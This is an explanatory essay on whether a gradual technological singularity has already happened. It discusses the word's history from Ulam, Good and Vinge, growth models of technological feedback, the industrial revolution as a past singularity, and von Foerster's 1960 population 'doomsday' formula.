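# Has a gradual technological singularity already happened?

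## The claim, and what "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period in which technical change escapes human prediction or control. Most writers on the subject put it in the future and expect machines more intelligent than people to cause it. A few think it has already happened, or that it began long ago and is still under way. In this idea of a gradual singularity, civilisation crossed the threshold as technical changes accumulated steadily over decades or longer, and no single year or invention was decisive.

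People who argue this way rely on three premises:

1. Technology improves the means of improving technology. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, for example.
2. This feedback has gone on long enough to carry civilisation past a threshold.
3. The sign of having crossed it is that no person can any longer master the whole of human knowledge, or even the whole of one large field.

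A person can accept some of the three without accepting all of them. Feedback could be real without having led to any threshold worth naming. Even without feedback, a library can become too large for anyone to read in full, because people keep adding books.

The view has no single founding text and appears in mailing-list posts, asides and short essays. One early wording comes from a 1998 debate about the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity". The economist Robin Hanson, who organised the debate, recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 of them did, and an open discussion then ran for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in the far future of technology. Damien Sullivan wrote there that "much of what we anticipate has already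 happened", and Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the passage in *Singularity* to answer it. Sullivan said he had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that people could already form superintelligences, namely companies, and that these made things too big for any one mind to grasp.

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson ends a short piece called *The Singularity* with the flat statement that it "has already happened". His test is different from Sullivan's. Bisson looks at his mother's lifetime and finds a world that she would not have recognised as a little girl. That is a test of how fast things change, and it has nothing to do with how much anyone knows. (When Sam Altman of OpenAI speaks of a singularity in progress, he means recent AI and not this longer history.)

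### What the word has meant

The word "singularity" came into writing about technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, who did founding work in game theory and the theory of computing and died in February 1957. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote in the same sentence that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

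That sentence is weak support for a definition. Ulam describes what a conversation was about, but he does not quote von Neumann directly, date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also described his first draft as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes. Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam does not say whether he had this meaning in mind.

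Still, Ulam's sentence suits the gradual claim because in it he attributes the singularity to technical progress in general and does not mention intelligent machines. It fits less well in that his singularity still lies ahead, whereas the claim is that it has already happened. Three pages later he reports von Neumann's regret that no one could now know most of pure mathematics, but he does not connect the two remarks.

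The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined people building a series of machines. The first would be potentially only as clever as a little lizard. The next would cost far more and have the potential of a human baby, and before long people would build one with the potential of the infant Isaac Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

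Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In his argument machines improve machines, whereas in the gradual claim people make the improvements throughout, using better and better tools.

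Vinge connected the word "singularity" to Good's argument. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arrive through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up", through very close links between people and computers, or through biology. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our old models must be discarded".

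Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but distinguished it from his own idea. He thought von Neumann seemed to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Believers in a gradual singularity return to the reading he set aside, and what they call the singularity is close to the glut he described.

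However, Vinge expected symptoms beforehand, and some of them look a lot like normal progress. He expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs and radical ideas to spread faster. When he began writing in the 1960s, such ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Someone who accepts Vinge's definition can therefore grant most of what Sullivan observed and read it as a sign that the singularity is approaching.

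In a later talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. A soft takeoff is gradual, but it still ends in greater-than-human minds, so it differs from a gradual singularity through ordinary progress. Vinge did move some way towards Sullivan's view when he remarked in the same talk that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

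"Singularity" had taken on several meanings by the time Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
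- Event horizon. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since foreseeing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart. This is Vinge's school.
- Intelligence explosion. The core claim is that minds smarter than any human could use their intelligence to become smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky put Good and himself here.

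The core claims support one another, in Yudkowsky's view, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both other schools. If the future is unpredictable, the trend line is worthless. If progress speeds up to the pace of transistors, the trend line is far too slow. (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom have divided up the meanings in other ways.)

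The gradual claim belongs mostly to the accelerating change school. Its first premise is that school's core claim, and it does not depend on smooth curves or precise forecasts. It also shares the event horizon school's idea of a world beyond anyone's understanding, but in this case ordinary human minds jointly produced what nobody understands. It does not draw on the intelligence explosion school.

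Yudkowsky also argued that a definition alone is not a thesis, because a thesis has premises and a conclusion that goes beyond them. His example was an older definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, which includes no claim about what follows. The gradual claim is a thesis in this sense only if loss of mastery is a sign of something else, such as a loss of prediction or control. If "singularity" means only that no one can know everything, the third premise is true by definition and nothing follows from it.

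### How technology speeds up its own improvement

Technological feedback is the process by which better technology makes the next improvement easier, cheaper or faster. It works in three ways. People can streamline a process by cutting waste while keeping the same methods, for instance by dropping a needless check or running two steps at once. They can redesign the bottleneck, the slowest step, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. Or they can make a new tool that does a step differently. Vinge's 1993 examples of such tools were programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which had already taken over much low-level drudgery.

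Suppose a workshop needs 100 hours to build a machine: 60 to cut the parts, 30 to fit them together and 10 to test it. The workshop then buys a tool that cuts parts ten times faster. Cutting now takes 6 hours, so the whole job takes 46 hours and is only about 2.2 times faster.

Fitting has become the bottleneck. Making cutting another ten times faster would save only 5.4 hours, and even instant cutting would leave 40 hours of work. So the workshop redesigns the parts to fit together without hand-filing, which makes fitting ten times faster too. The job then takes 6 + 3 + 10 = 19 hours. Testing, which used to be a tenth of the work, is now more than half of it. To make the whole job ten times faster, the workshop also has to speed up testing tenfold, which brings the total to 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 hours.

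This becomes feedback only when the finished machine helps to build the next one, for example by cutting or testing parts better than the old equipment. A workshop that sells all its machines to furniture makers speeds up once, but the gain doesn't compound.

Each time one limiting step is sped up, another becomes the limit, and it may be harder to speed up than the last. Some steps stay slow for a long time, such as an experiment that has to run for a year. Vinge described how a limit of this kind could prevent the singularity. Machines would become very powerful, but hardware would then stop improving because people could not automate the design work that further improvements needed.

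### Why feedback does not settle the outcome

A small amount of mathematics shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Let x be the level of technology, measured in some agreed way, and let t be time in years. One simple model is

dx/dt = a x^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which x grows. The number a sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage rate of growth, a x^b, so b determines how that rate changes as technology improves.

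If b = 0, the percentage growth rate never changes, so x grows exponentially. It gets very large but never becomes infinite at a finite date. With a = 0.02, x grows at 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years.

If b is above 0, the percentage rate rises with x. This is hyperbolic growth. Solving the equation from a starting level x0 gives

x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − a b t

The right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a b x0^b). At that moment x^(−b) is zero, so x is infinite. With a = 0.02, b = 1 and x0 = 1, this happens in year 50.

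If b is below 0, the percentage rate falls as x grows. Technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The three cases look like this when x starts at 1 and grows at 2% in the first year:

| b | Growth rate when x = 4 | Year x reaches 2 | Year x reaches 4 | Year x reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1% | 41 | 100 | 183 |
| 0 | 2% | 35 | 69 | 104 |
| 1 | 8% | 25 | 37.5 | 43.75 |

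All three rows contain feedback, because in each a higher x makes x grow by more units per year. This is true whenever b is above −1. So evidence that better tools help people make better tools does not show which row applies. Good's argument has the same gap. It may well follow that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but the argument does not establish whether the gains get larger or smaller from one round to the next.

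In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave an example of how they might get smaller. He considered the possibility that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount each time. Software would then improve linearly while hardware improved exponentially, which corresponds to b = −1. He presented this as one way for the singularity not to happen and gave no measurements for it.

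Measuring b is hard when it is close to zero. With b = 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the other numbers as before, x reaches 2.87, 2.72 and 2.59 after 50 years. Neighbouring values differ by about 5%, which is less than the likely error in any index of "technology". Yet the first series becomes infinite in year 500 and the other two never do. No real quantity becomes infinite, so that date is an upper limit on how long the formula can hold. Vinge himself said that his singularity did not necessarily involve anything becoming infinite.

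### Where a threshold could lie

Exponential growth makes a threshold hard to identify. The writer Kevin Kelly explains why in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from about 2006 that he has since reposted. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot up at the end of the chart. If the chart is extended by ten years, the old steep part looks flat and a new steep part appears at the new end. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have put the takeoff in 1800. Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

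His argument holds for b = 0, where every stretch of the curve has the same shape, but it fails for b above 0, because the date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on when the chart is drawn.

If growth is exponential, the curve has no threshold of its own, so the threshold has to come from something else. The third premise supplies the natural candidate, which is the capacity of one human mind. The amount a person can learn in a lifetime changes slowly, so a growing body of knowledge will exceed it at some point, and that crossing has at least a rough date.

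Almost any growth in a field's literature eventually makes it more than one person can read in a lifetime. A person who reads 10,000 pages a year for 50 years gets through 500,000 pages. A field that adds a steady 1,000 pages a year passes that total after 500 years, with no acceleration and no help from better tools. People's inability to master a whole field is therefore weak evidence of feedback.

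It also doesn't obviously mean a loss of control. Perhaps no one person understands a whole 747, but Boeing's engineers could build it and airlines could fly it on schedule. Their knowledge is distributed across the group, which can use it although no member has all of it. Yudkowsky answered Sullivan similarly in 1998. He agreed that corporations have some abilities that no individual has, but he wanted to reserve "superintelligence" for something far greater than human.

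Yudkowsky thought Sullivan had described a horizon, which depends on where one stands. He divided history into five "speed phases" with ever shorter doubling times: hunting and gathering, agriculture, the printing press, industry, and a coming phase in which software would find people the information they most wanted. The world of 1998 lay beyond an ancient Greek's prediction horizon, but it would look slow to people in some later phase. So people who think of the past usually say humanity has passed the horizon, while those who think of the future usually say it hasn't.

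Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, disliked the word "horizon" for the coming change because it suggested a change like earlier ones, which people had adapted to through the innate flexibility of the human mind. He expected the next change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. By his measure, a world that its inhabitants find ordinary has not been through a singularity, even if each of them knows little about how it works.

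Kelly replies that language and writing were singularities of a sort, but that the people who acquired them would have noticed only slow, continuous change. The break is visible in retrospect, from the new level. If he is right, feeling that life is normal is not evidence for or against a singularity having happened, and people in the middle of a transition cannot tell from their own experience whether they are in one.

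## The industrial revolution as a singularity already past

If people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect, as Kelly thinks, the industrial revolution is an obvious candidate. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in a short blog post of 28 November 2010, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity has already happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918".

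Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion". His argument is a list of six things people expect of a singularity, with "Check" written after each. He gives few examples, but they can be found in nineteenth-century history.

### Shalizi's six criteria

He begins with technology that grows exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it far ahead. The historian Henry Adams attempted such an extrapolation in 1904. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts how Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. British coal output peaked in 1913, and oil later replaced coal for many uses. Anyone who had extended the coal curve would have got the fuel wrong, though perhaps not the general direction.

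Shalizi's next criterion is a massive and disorienting change in how people live, think and organise themselves. By the 1851 census, about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), health, economic well-being and energy use all changed course around the time of the industrial revolution, and neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine seems to have changed them as much on its own.

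The industrial revolution also ended long-standing limits on transport and communication. Perell notes in *The Singularity is Here* that the cost of moving goods over land fell about tenfold in the early stages of industrialisation. Before that, overland transport was so expensive that most markets stayed small. Messages sped up even more than goods. From 1866 a telegraph cable carried them across the Atlantic in minutes, while a ship took more than a week.

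The fusion of humanity and machines is harder to confirm. Shalizi doesn't explain what he means by it, but factory work is a plausible example, since a steam engine drove the looms and the weavers had to keep up with it. Weavers left their machines when they went home, though, and writers who expect a future singularity usually mean a more literal fusion, such as the very close links between people and computers that Vinge described.

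Shalizi's fifth item is the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems" for processing information, communicating and controlling people. His examples are the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell describe one case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades, so that a buyer could order a grade without inspecting the grain. A grade conveyed only the small part of a farmer's knowledge about a crop that a distant buyer needed. The system also favoured the owners of grain elevators, who could mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a more valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they found it hard to organise against rules that looked purely technical.

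Finally, Shalizi thinks these systems have an implacable drive to expand and to draw in more of the world. Between 1854 and 1858, for instance, the United States used the threat of naval force to open Japanese ports to its ships and then to trade. Shalizi settles for "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" would make the systems sound too human. But the people who sent warships to Japan did have a purpose, and it's hard to see how anyone could test whether the trading system had a drive of its own beyond the aims of the people in it.

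### DeLong's evidence and Mason's addition

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) agrees with Shalizi, mainly because of how work has changed. For most of history, typical people hunted, farmed, wove, cleaned, dug and built. In the richest cities today, few people do any of this, and those who still farm, mine or manufacture mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research or provide other services. These cities have enough food, shelter and clothing that nobody in them needs to be hungry, wet or cold.

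DeLong also compares the pace of change. Before 1800, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the start, and a historian had to look across perhaps 500 years to see economic change clearly. Since about 1750, economic change has been fast enough to drive the rest of history.

But the change had not reached everyone by 2013. Only 10% of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and only 5% in countries above $40,000, so DeLong calls the new world half-made. In his account, its possibilities opened up from 1750 to 1870 and its lasting patterns formed from 1870 to 2010, though in a later introduction to the same post he dates the singularity itself to 1776–1914. He agrees with Shalizi about the size of the change but is much less sure that it is complete.

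The economist J. W. Mason also endorsed the list in *The Singularity Is Over*, though he would have replaced "self-regulating market system" with "Capital". He added that "by any reasonable metric" technological innovation had been slower over the past half-century than in any earlier 50-year period since the end of the eighteenth century, but he didn't name a metric. If he is right, this is a problem for the gradual claim, which relies on feedback that has continued into recent decades. A reader replied that much of the world, such as China, was still industrialising.

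### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, tried to measure the break. He took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and fitted curves to 54 data points covering two million years. He proposed that history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at regular intervals.

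| Mode | Doubling time, rounded | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model | When the mode became dominant in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The rounded figures are from Hanson's later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in which he judged the industrial revolution "worthy of the name 'singularity'". He estimated that farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as farming ones. The two figures for industry differ because his preferred model treats the 15-year doubling time as a stage in an unfinished transition.

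Within a growth mode, new inventions keep the economy growing but do not shorten its doubling time. In a 2004 essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list, Hanson puts nearly all famous inventions in this category, including writing, printing presses, electricity and even steam engines.

A jump between growth modes happens when an activity that already grows much faster than the rest of the economy becomes large enough to drive total growth. Suppose farming output doubles every 900 years, and a small industrial sector, a thousandth of the size, doubles every 15 years. Total output at first grows at about 0.08% a year. After 75 years it grows at 0.2%, which nobody would notice without good statistics. After 150 years the two sectors are nearly equal in size and total growth has reached 2.3%. After 225 years it is 4.6%, close to the industrial sector's own rate of 4.7%.

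In this example, each sector grows at a constant percentage rate, so b = 0 in the growth equation dx/dt = a x^(1+b). The economy as a whole moves from a low value of a to a high one. Its percentage growth rate rises during the changeover and then levels off, but someone who looked only at the total during the changeover might expect the rise to continue.

The example follows Hanson's simpler model, which adds the modes together. To make this fit the slow arrival of industry, he had to include an extra mode that doubled every 58 years and took over in about 1730, and he found it difficult to say what this mode was. His preferred model combines the output of an old mode, M, and a new one, N, as

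total output = (M^p + N^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is ordinary addition. A higher p makes the switch sharper, and a positive p close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit gave p = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. For instance, better farming freed workers for factories.

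Hanson's account gives the gradual claim some support, since the industrial transition was slow and enormous. It also weakens the argument that feedback leads to a threshold. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson points out that feedback loops are common. Denser cities produce more innovation, for example, and innovation allows taller buildings and denser cities. There may be millions of such loops, but he counts only about five jumps in growth, including those before humans, so most loops cannot have caused one. Finding another loop is therefore poor evidence that a jump is coming or has happened.

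The growth modes rest partly on data about foraging and early farming that Hanson admits, in *Testing My Growth Model*, are "pretty poor". DeLong calculated most of his early output figures from population, so they are not independent measurements of production. The modes fitted Hanson's series with an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for a single hyperbolic curve, but other researchers still prefer one continuous acceleration. A participant in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that, with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics could add much to a verbal argument.

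*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) describes how one unchanging process could produce the break. People make new technologies by combining old ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster and faster. For a long time population grew along with technology, and income per person stayed flat. Eventually new combinations arrived faster than population could grow, and incomes began to rise steadily. In this account, the industrial revolution needed no special cause, and people crossed a definite threshold without doing anything unusual at the time.

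### Whether it ended in 1918

Growth figures do not support Shalizi's end date of 1918, because a good part of the acceleration came later. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on DeLong's estimates, lists how long world output took to double. The doublings that ended in 1900 and 1940 took 40 years each, the one that ended in 1960 took 20, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15.

Growth has since slowed. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate output doubles in about 23 years. Hanson's preferred model projected that the doubling time would fall toward 6.3 years, which would take growth of nearly 12% a year, but so far the doubling time has risen.

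Hanson's work also complicates Shalizi's first criterion. When Hanson fitted his simpler model using only data up to 1900, it predicted a 35-fold rise in world output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred model predicted only a 22-fold rise. Hanson chose both models when the century was nearly over, which made success easier, and neither could have predicted antibiotics or computers in 1900. Still, total output may have been more predictable than the technologies behind it.

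Shalizi's original version, in which the singularity ended in 1918, conflicts with the idea that one is under way now. Computers and other later developments would belong to its aftermath, and anyone who sees a singularity in recent decades would have to argue for a second one. In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi say instead that the singularity "began two centuries ago", and they treat AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". That removes the conflict, but a singularity with no end date is hard to distinguish from modern history in general.

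Musgrave and Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, argue that the nineteenth century may have been either a singularity, in which industry permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another, or an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of power. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries more generally about treating the present as a continuation of the past. He thinks historical analogies tend to console people and lead them to underestimate how new their situation is.

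### A singularity without a superhuman mind

Nothing on Shalizi's list involves a mind greater than a human one, and Vinge considered such a mind the essence of the singularity. A reader made this objection in a comment on a reply to Shalizi on The New Atlantis website. According to the reply, a singularity that can happen unnoticed cannot be the one its believers hope for. This is a fair point about their hopes, but it does not show that the nineteenth-century change was any smaller than Shalizi thinks.

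Shalizi answers that markets and bureaucracies already process information in ways no person does. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) explains this with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A company that makes car batteries needs lithium, but its managers don't have to know how miners extract it. They only need the price, which reflects a huge amount of knowledge scattered among people who never meet. No individual could collect all that knowledge, let alone work out from it what everyone should produce. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, DeLong (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems for this reason.

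Shalizi, though, calls these systems "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", whereas Sullivan was willing to call companies superintelligences. Shalizi's answer therefore doesn't satisfy Vinge's definition, because it replaces the superhuman mind with a superhuman capacity for one kind of task. People still have to design and reform the institutions that perform that task.

The remaining disagreement is about control. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually made each disruption governable through new norms and institutions. Yet some of those institutions are the bureaucracies that Shalizi counts as part of the singularity. In a 2023 essay for The Economist, quoted in DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, Farrell and Shalizi accept that people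 retain some control over them, and say that people gain freedom by using bureaucracy to limit markets and democracy to hold bureaucrats to account. As with the Boeing 747, people can manage such a system together even if none of them understands all of it.

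## World population and output, and the forecast for November 2026

World population long followed a curve that has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for this curve in the journal *Science* in November 1960 and put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026. The world had about 8.3 billion people on that day, going by the figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

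### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The bracket is the time left until the forecast date. As it shrinks to zero, N goes to infinity.

In 1960, 66.87 years were left until the forecast date. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, so N is about 2.8 billion, close to the true population of 3.0 billion. In 2020, 6.87 years were left, so N is about 26.6 billion, but the true population was 7.9 billion.

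The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, or about 1% a year with a century left and about 10% a year with a decade left. Each doubling takes roughly half of the remaining time. In the growth equation dx/dt = a x^(1+b), b is therefore about 1.

The fit was good for such a long period, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, from the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The curve fits the distant past less well, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

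Nobody could have derived an exact day from these data, because the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The day given, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, according to an article in UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020) that calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". Many people took the formula seriously at the time. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern (2026) describes the paper as something of a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world, and Time introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race".

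Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that forecasting with a model that never changes is hopeless, and to persuade people to act on population growth before the planet's limits forced them to. The doomsday paper fits this account fairly well. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way to keep the average family to just over two children.

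Von Foerster and colleagues also offered a reason for the curve. Most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding slows their population growth. People can communicate and form coalitions, and they suggested that a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, so its growth rate would rise with its size. They did not explain what the coalition produces that has this effect.

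### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that it produces ideas. His paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*, begins with a fixed amount of land. Let A be the level of technology and p the number of people. Output is

output = A p^m

where m is between 0 and 1. Because the land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls as population grows.

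Kremer then assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population adjusts to the food supply. When income per person is above subsistence, more children survive and population rises until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore raises population but not income per person. The number of people the land can support is proportional to A^(1/(1−m)). If m is two-thirds, for instance, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

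The last assumption is about where technology comes from. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and each idea helps all of them. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where g is a constant, and so

growth rate of population = g p / (1 − m)

A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues found.

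Kremer tested this using population estimates that start at about 125,000 people a million years ago. The growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to population until the second half of the twentieth century. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounted for about 92% of the variation in growth rates. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both series rise over time and would correlate even if neither affected the other, and because the prehistoric figures are guesses.

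Kremer's other test compares populations that were isolated from one another, so it does not depend on long time series. Rising seas separated them when the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age. If Kremer was right, the places with the most people should have made the fastest technical progress and become the most crowded. By about 1500, when contact resumed, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania had a few thousand people and some of the simplest tools known, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

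The order is the one Kremer expected, but there are only five cases, and they differ in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The assumption that every population has the same share of inventors is also too simple. Song dynasty China and eighteenth-century England each contributed far more inventions than other places with as many people. Kremer's model explains the broad acceleration better than it explains where and when it happened.

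### How the loop broke

The loop works only if extra output leads to extra people, and this stopped happening in the second half of the twentieth century. World population growth sped up at first, because vaccines, antibiotics and cleaner water cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s. Then birth rates fell. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Population growth is now about 0.85% a year.

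Richer families had fewer children for several reasons. Parents could expect their children to survive, and they spent more on each child's schooling. Women with an education and a chance of paid work gave up more by staying at home, and contraception gave couples more control. Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, finds that prosperity and women's education have consistently accompanied low fertility over the past half-century. Governments also contributed to the decline in births, most forcefully in China, so wealth does not fully explain it. Kremer allowed for such a change in the fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough.

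The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Willms, points out that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway from publication to the forecast date. But the growth rate had been falling for about 25 years and was half what the formula required. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula still worked, because population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s and the lead took decades to disappear.

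The world gained roughly 75 million people in 1970 and gains roughly 70 million a year now, although the population has more than doubled. In the growth equation, b has fallen from about 1 to about −1, so a larger population no longer leads to larger yearly increases, at least for now.

### A cancelled singularity

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggests that population and technology drove each other up a hyperbolic curve towards a singularity, which was cancelled when population growth slowed in the 1960s. In his account, machines made up for some of the missing people, but the world could no longer turn growth into new researchers at an ever faster rate. He thinks AI might restart the loop. The audio version from SSC Podcast (2019) opens with a warning that the essay is "very speculative", and Alexander credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher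 Paul Christiano.

Human biology would have stopped the curve anyway, although "cancelled" suggests that it would otherwise have carried on. The highest national birth rates on record are only about 5 or 6 births a year for every 100 people. Even if nobody ever died, 5 births per 100 people would mean growth of 5% a year, and the formula passes that rate in 2007. Smaller families made the break come a few decades earlier. For the loop to continue much beyond 2007, something other than extra people would have had to produce the new ideas.

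Alexander's reading also conflicts with the claim that a singularity has already happened. If he is right, the world was heading for a singularity until about 1960 and then turned away from it. Someone could reply that the turn itself was the threshold. The historian Korotayev (2018) says something close to this in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, but he places the turn in the 2020s. He took a list of milestones used by Ray Kurzweil, running from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and found that their frequency closely follows the curve 2.054 / (2029 − t). He thinks 2029 is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which change slows down for a long time, and sees no reason to expect an explosion around that date.

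The fit is extremely close, but it's weak evidence. People who compile such lists know recent history in much more detail than ancient history, so they tend to choose milestones that cluster near the present. Such a list will point to a singularity near the time of writing even if the real pace of change is steady. Population estimates have their own problems, but they don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is important enough to count.

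### Nordhaus's tests for an explosion in output

For most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so world output rose and fell with population. Growth in both also slowed at around the same time. Output growth has fallen from about 4.7% a year between 1960 and 1975 to a forecast 3.1% in 2026, and slower population growth arithmetically accounts for just over 1 percentage point of that drop. A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought it plausible that population growth had driven past acceleration, but did not expect it to do so in the future.

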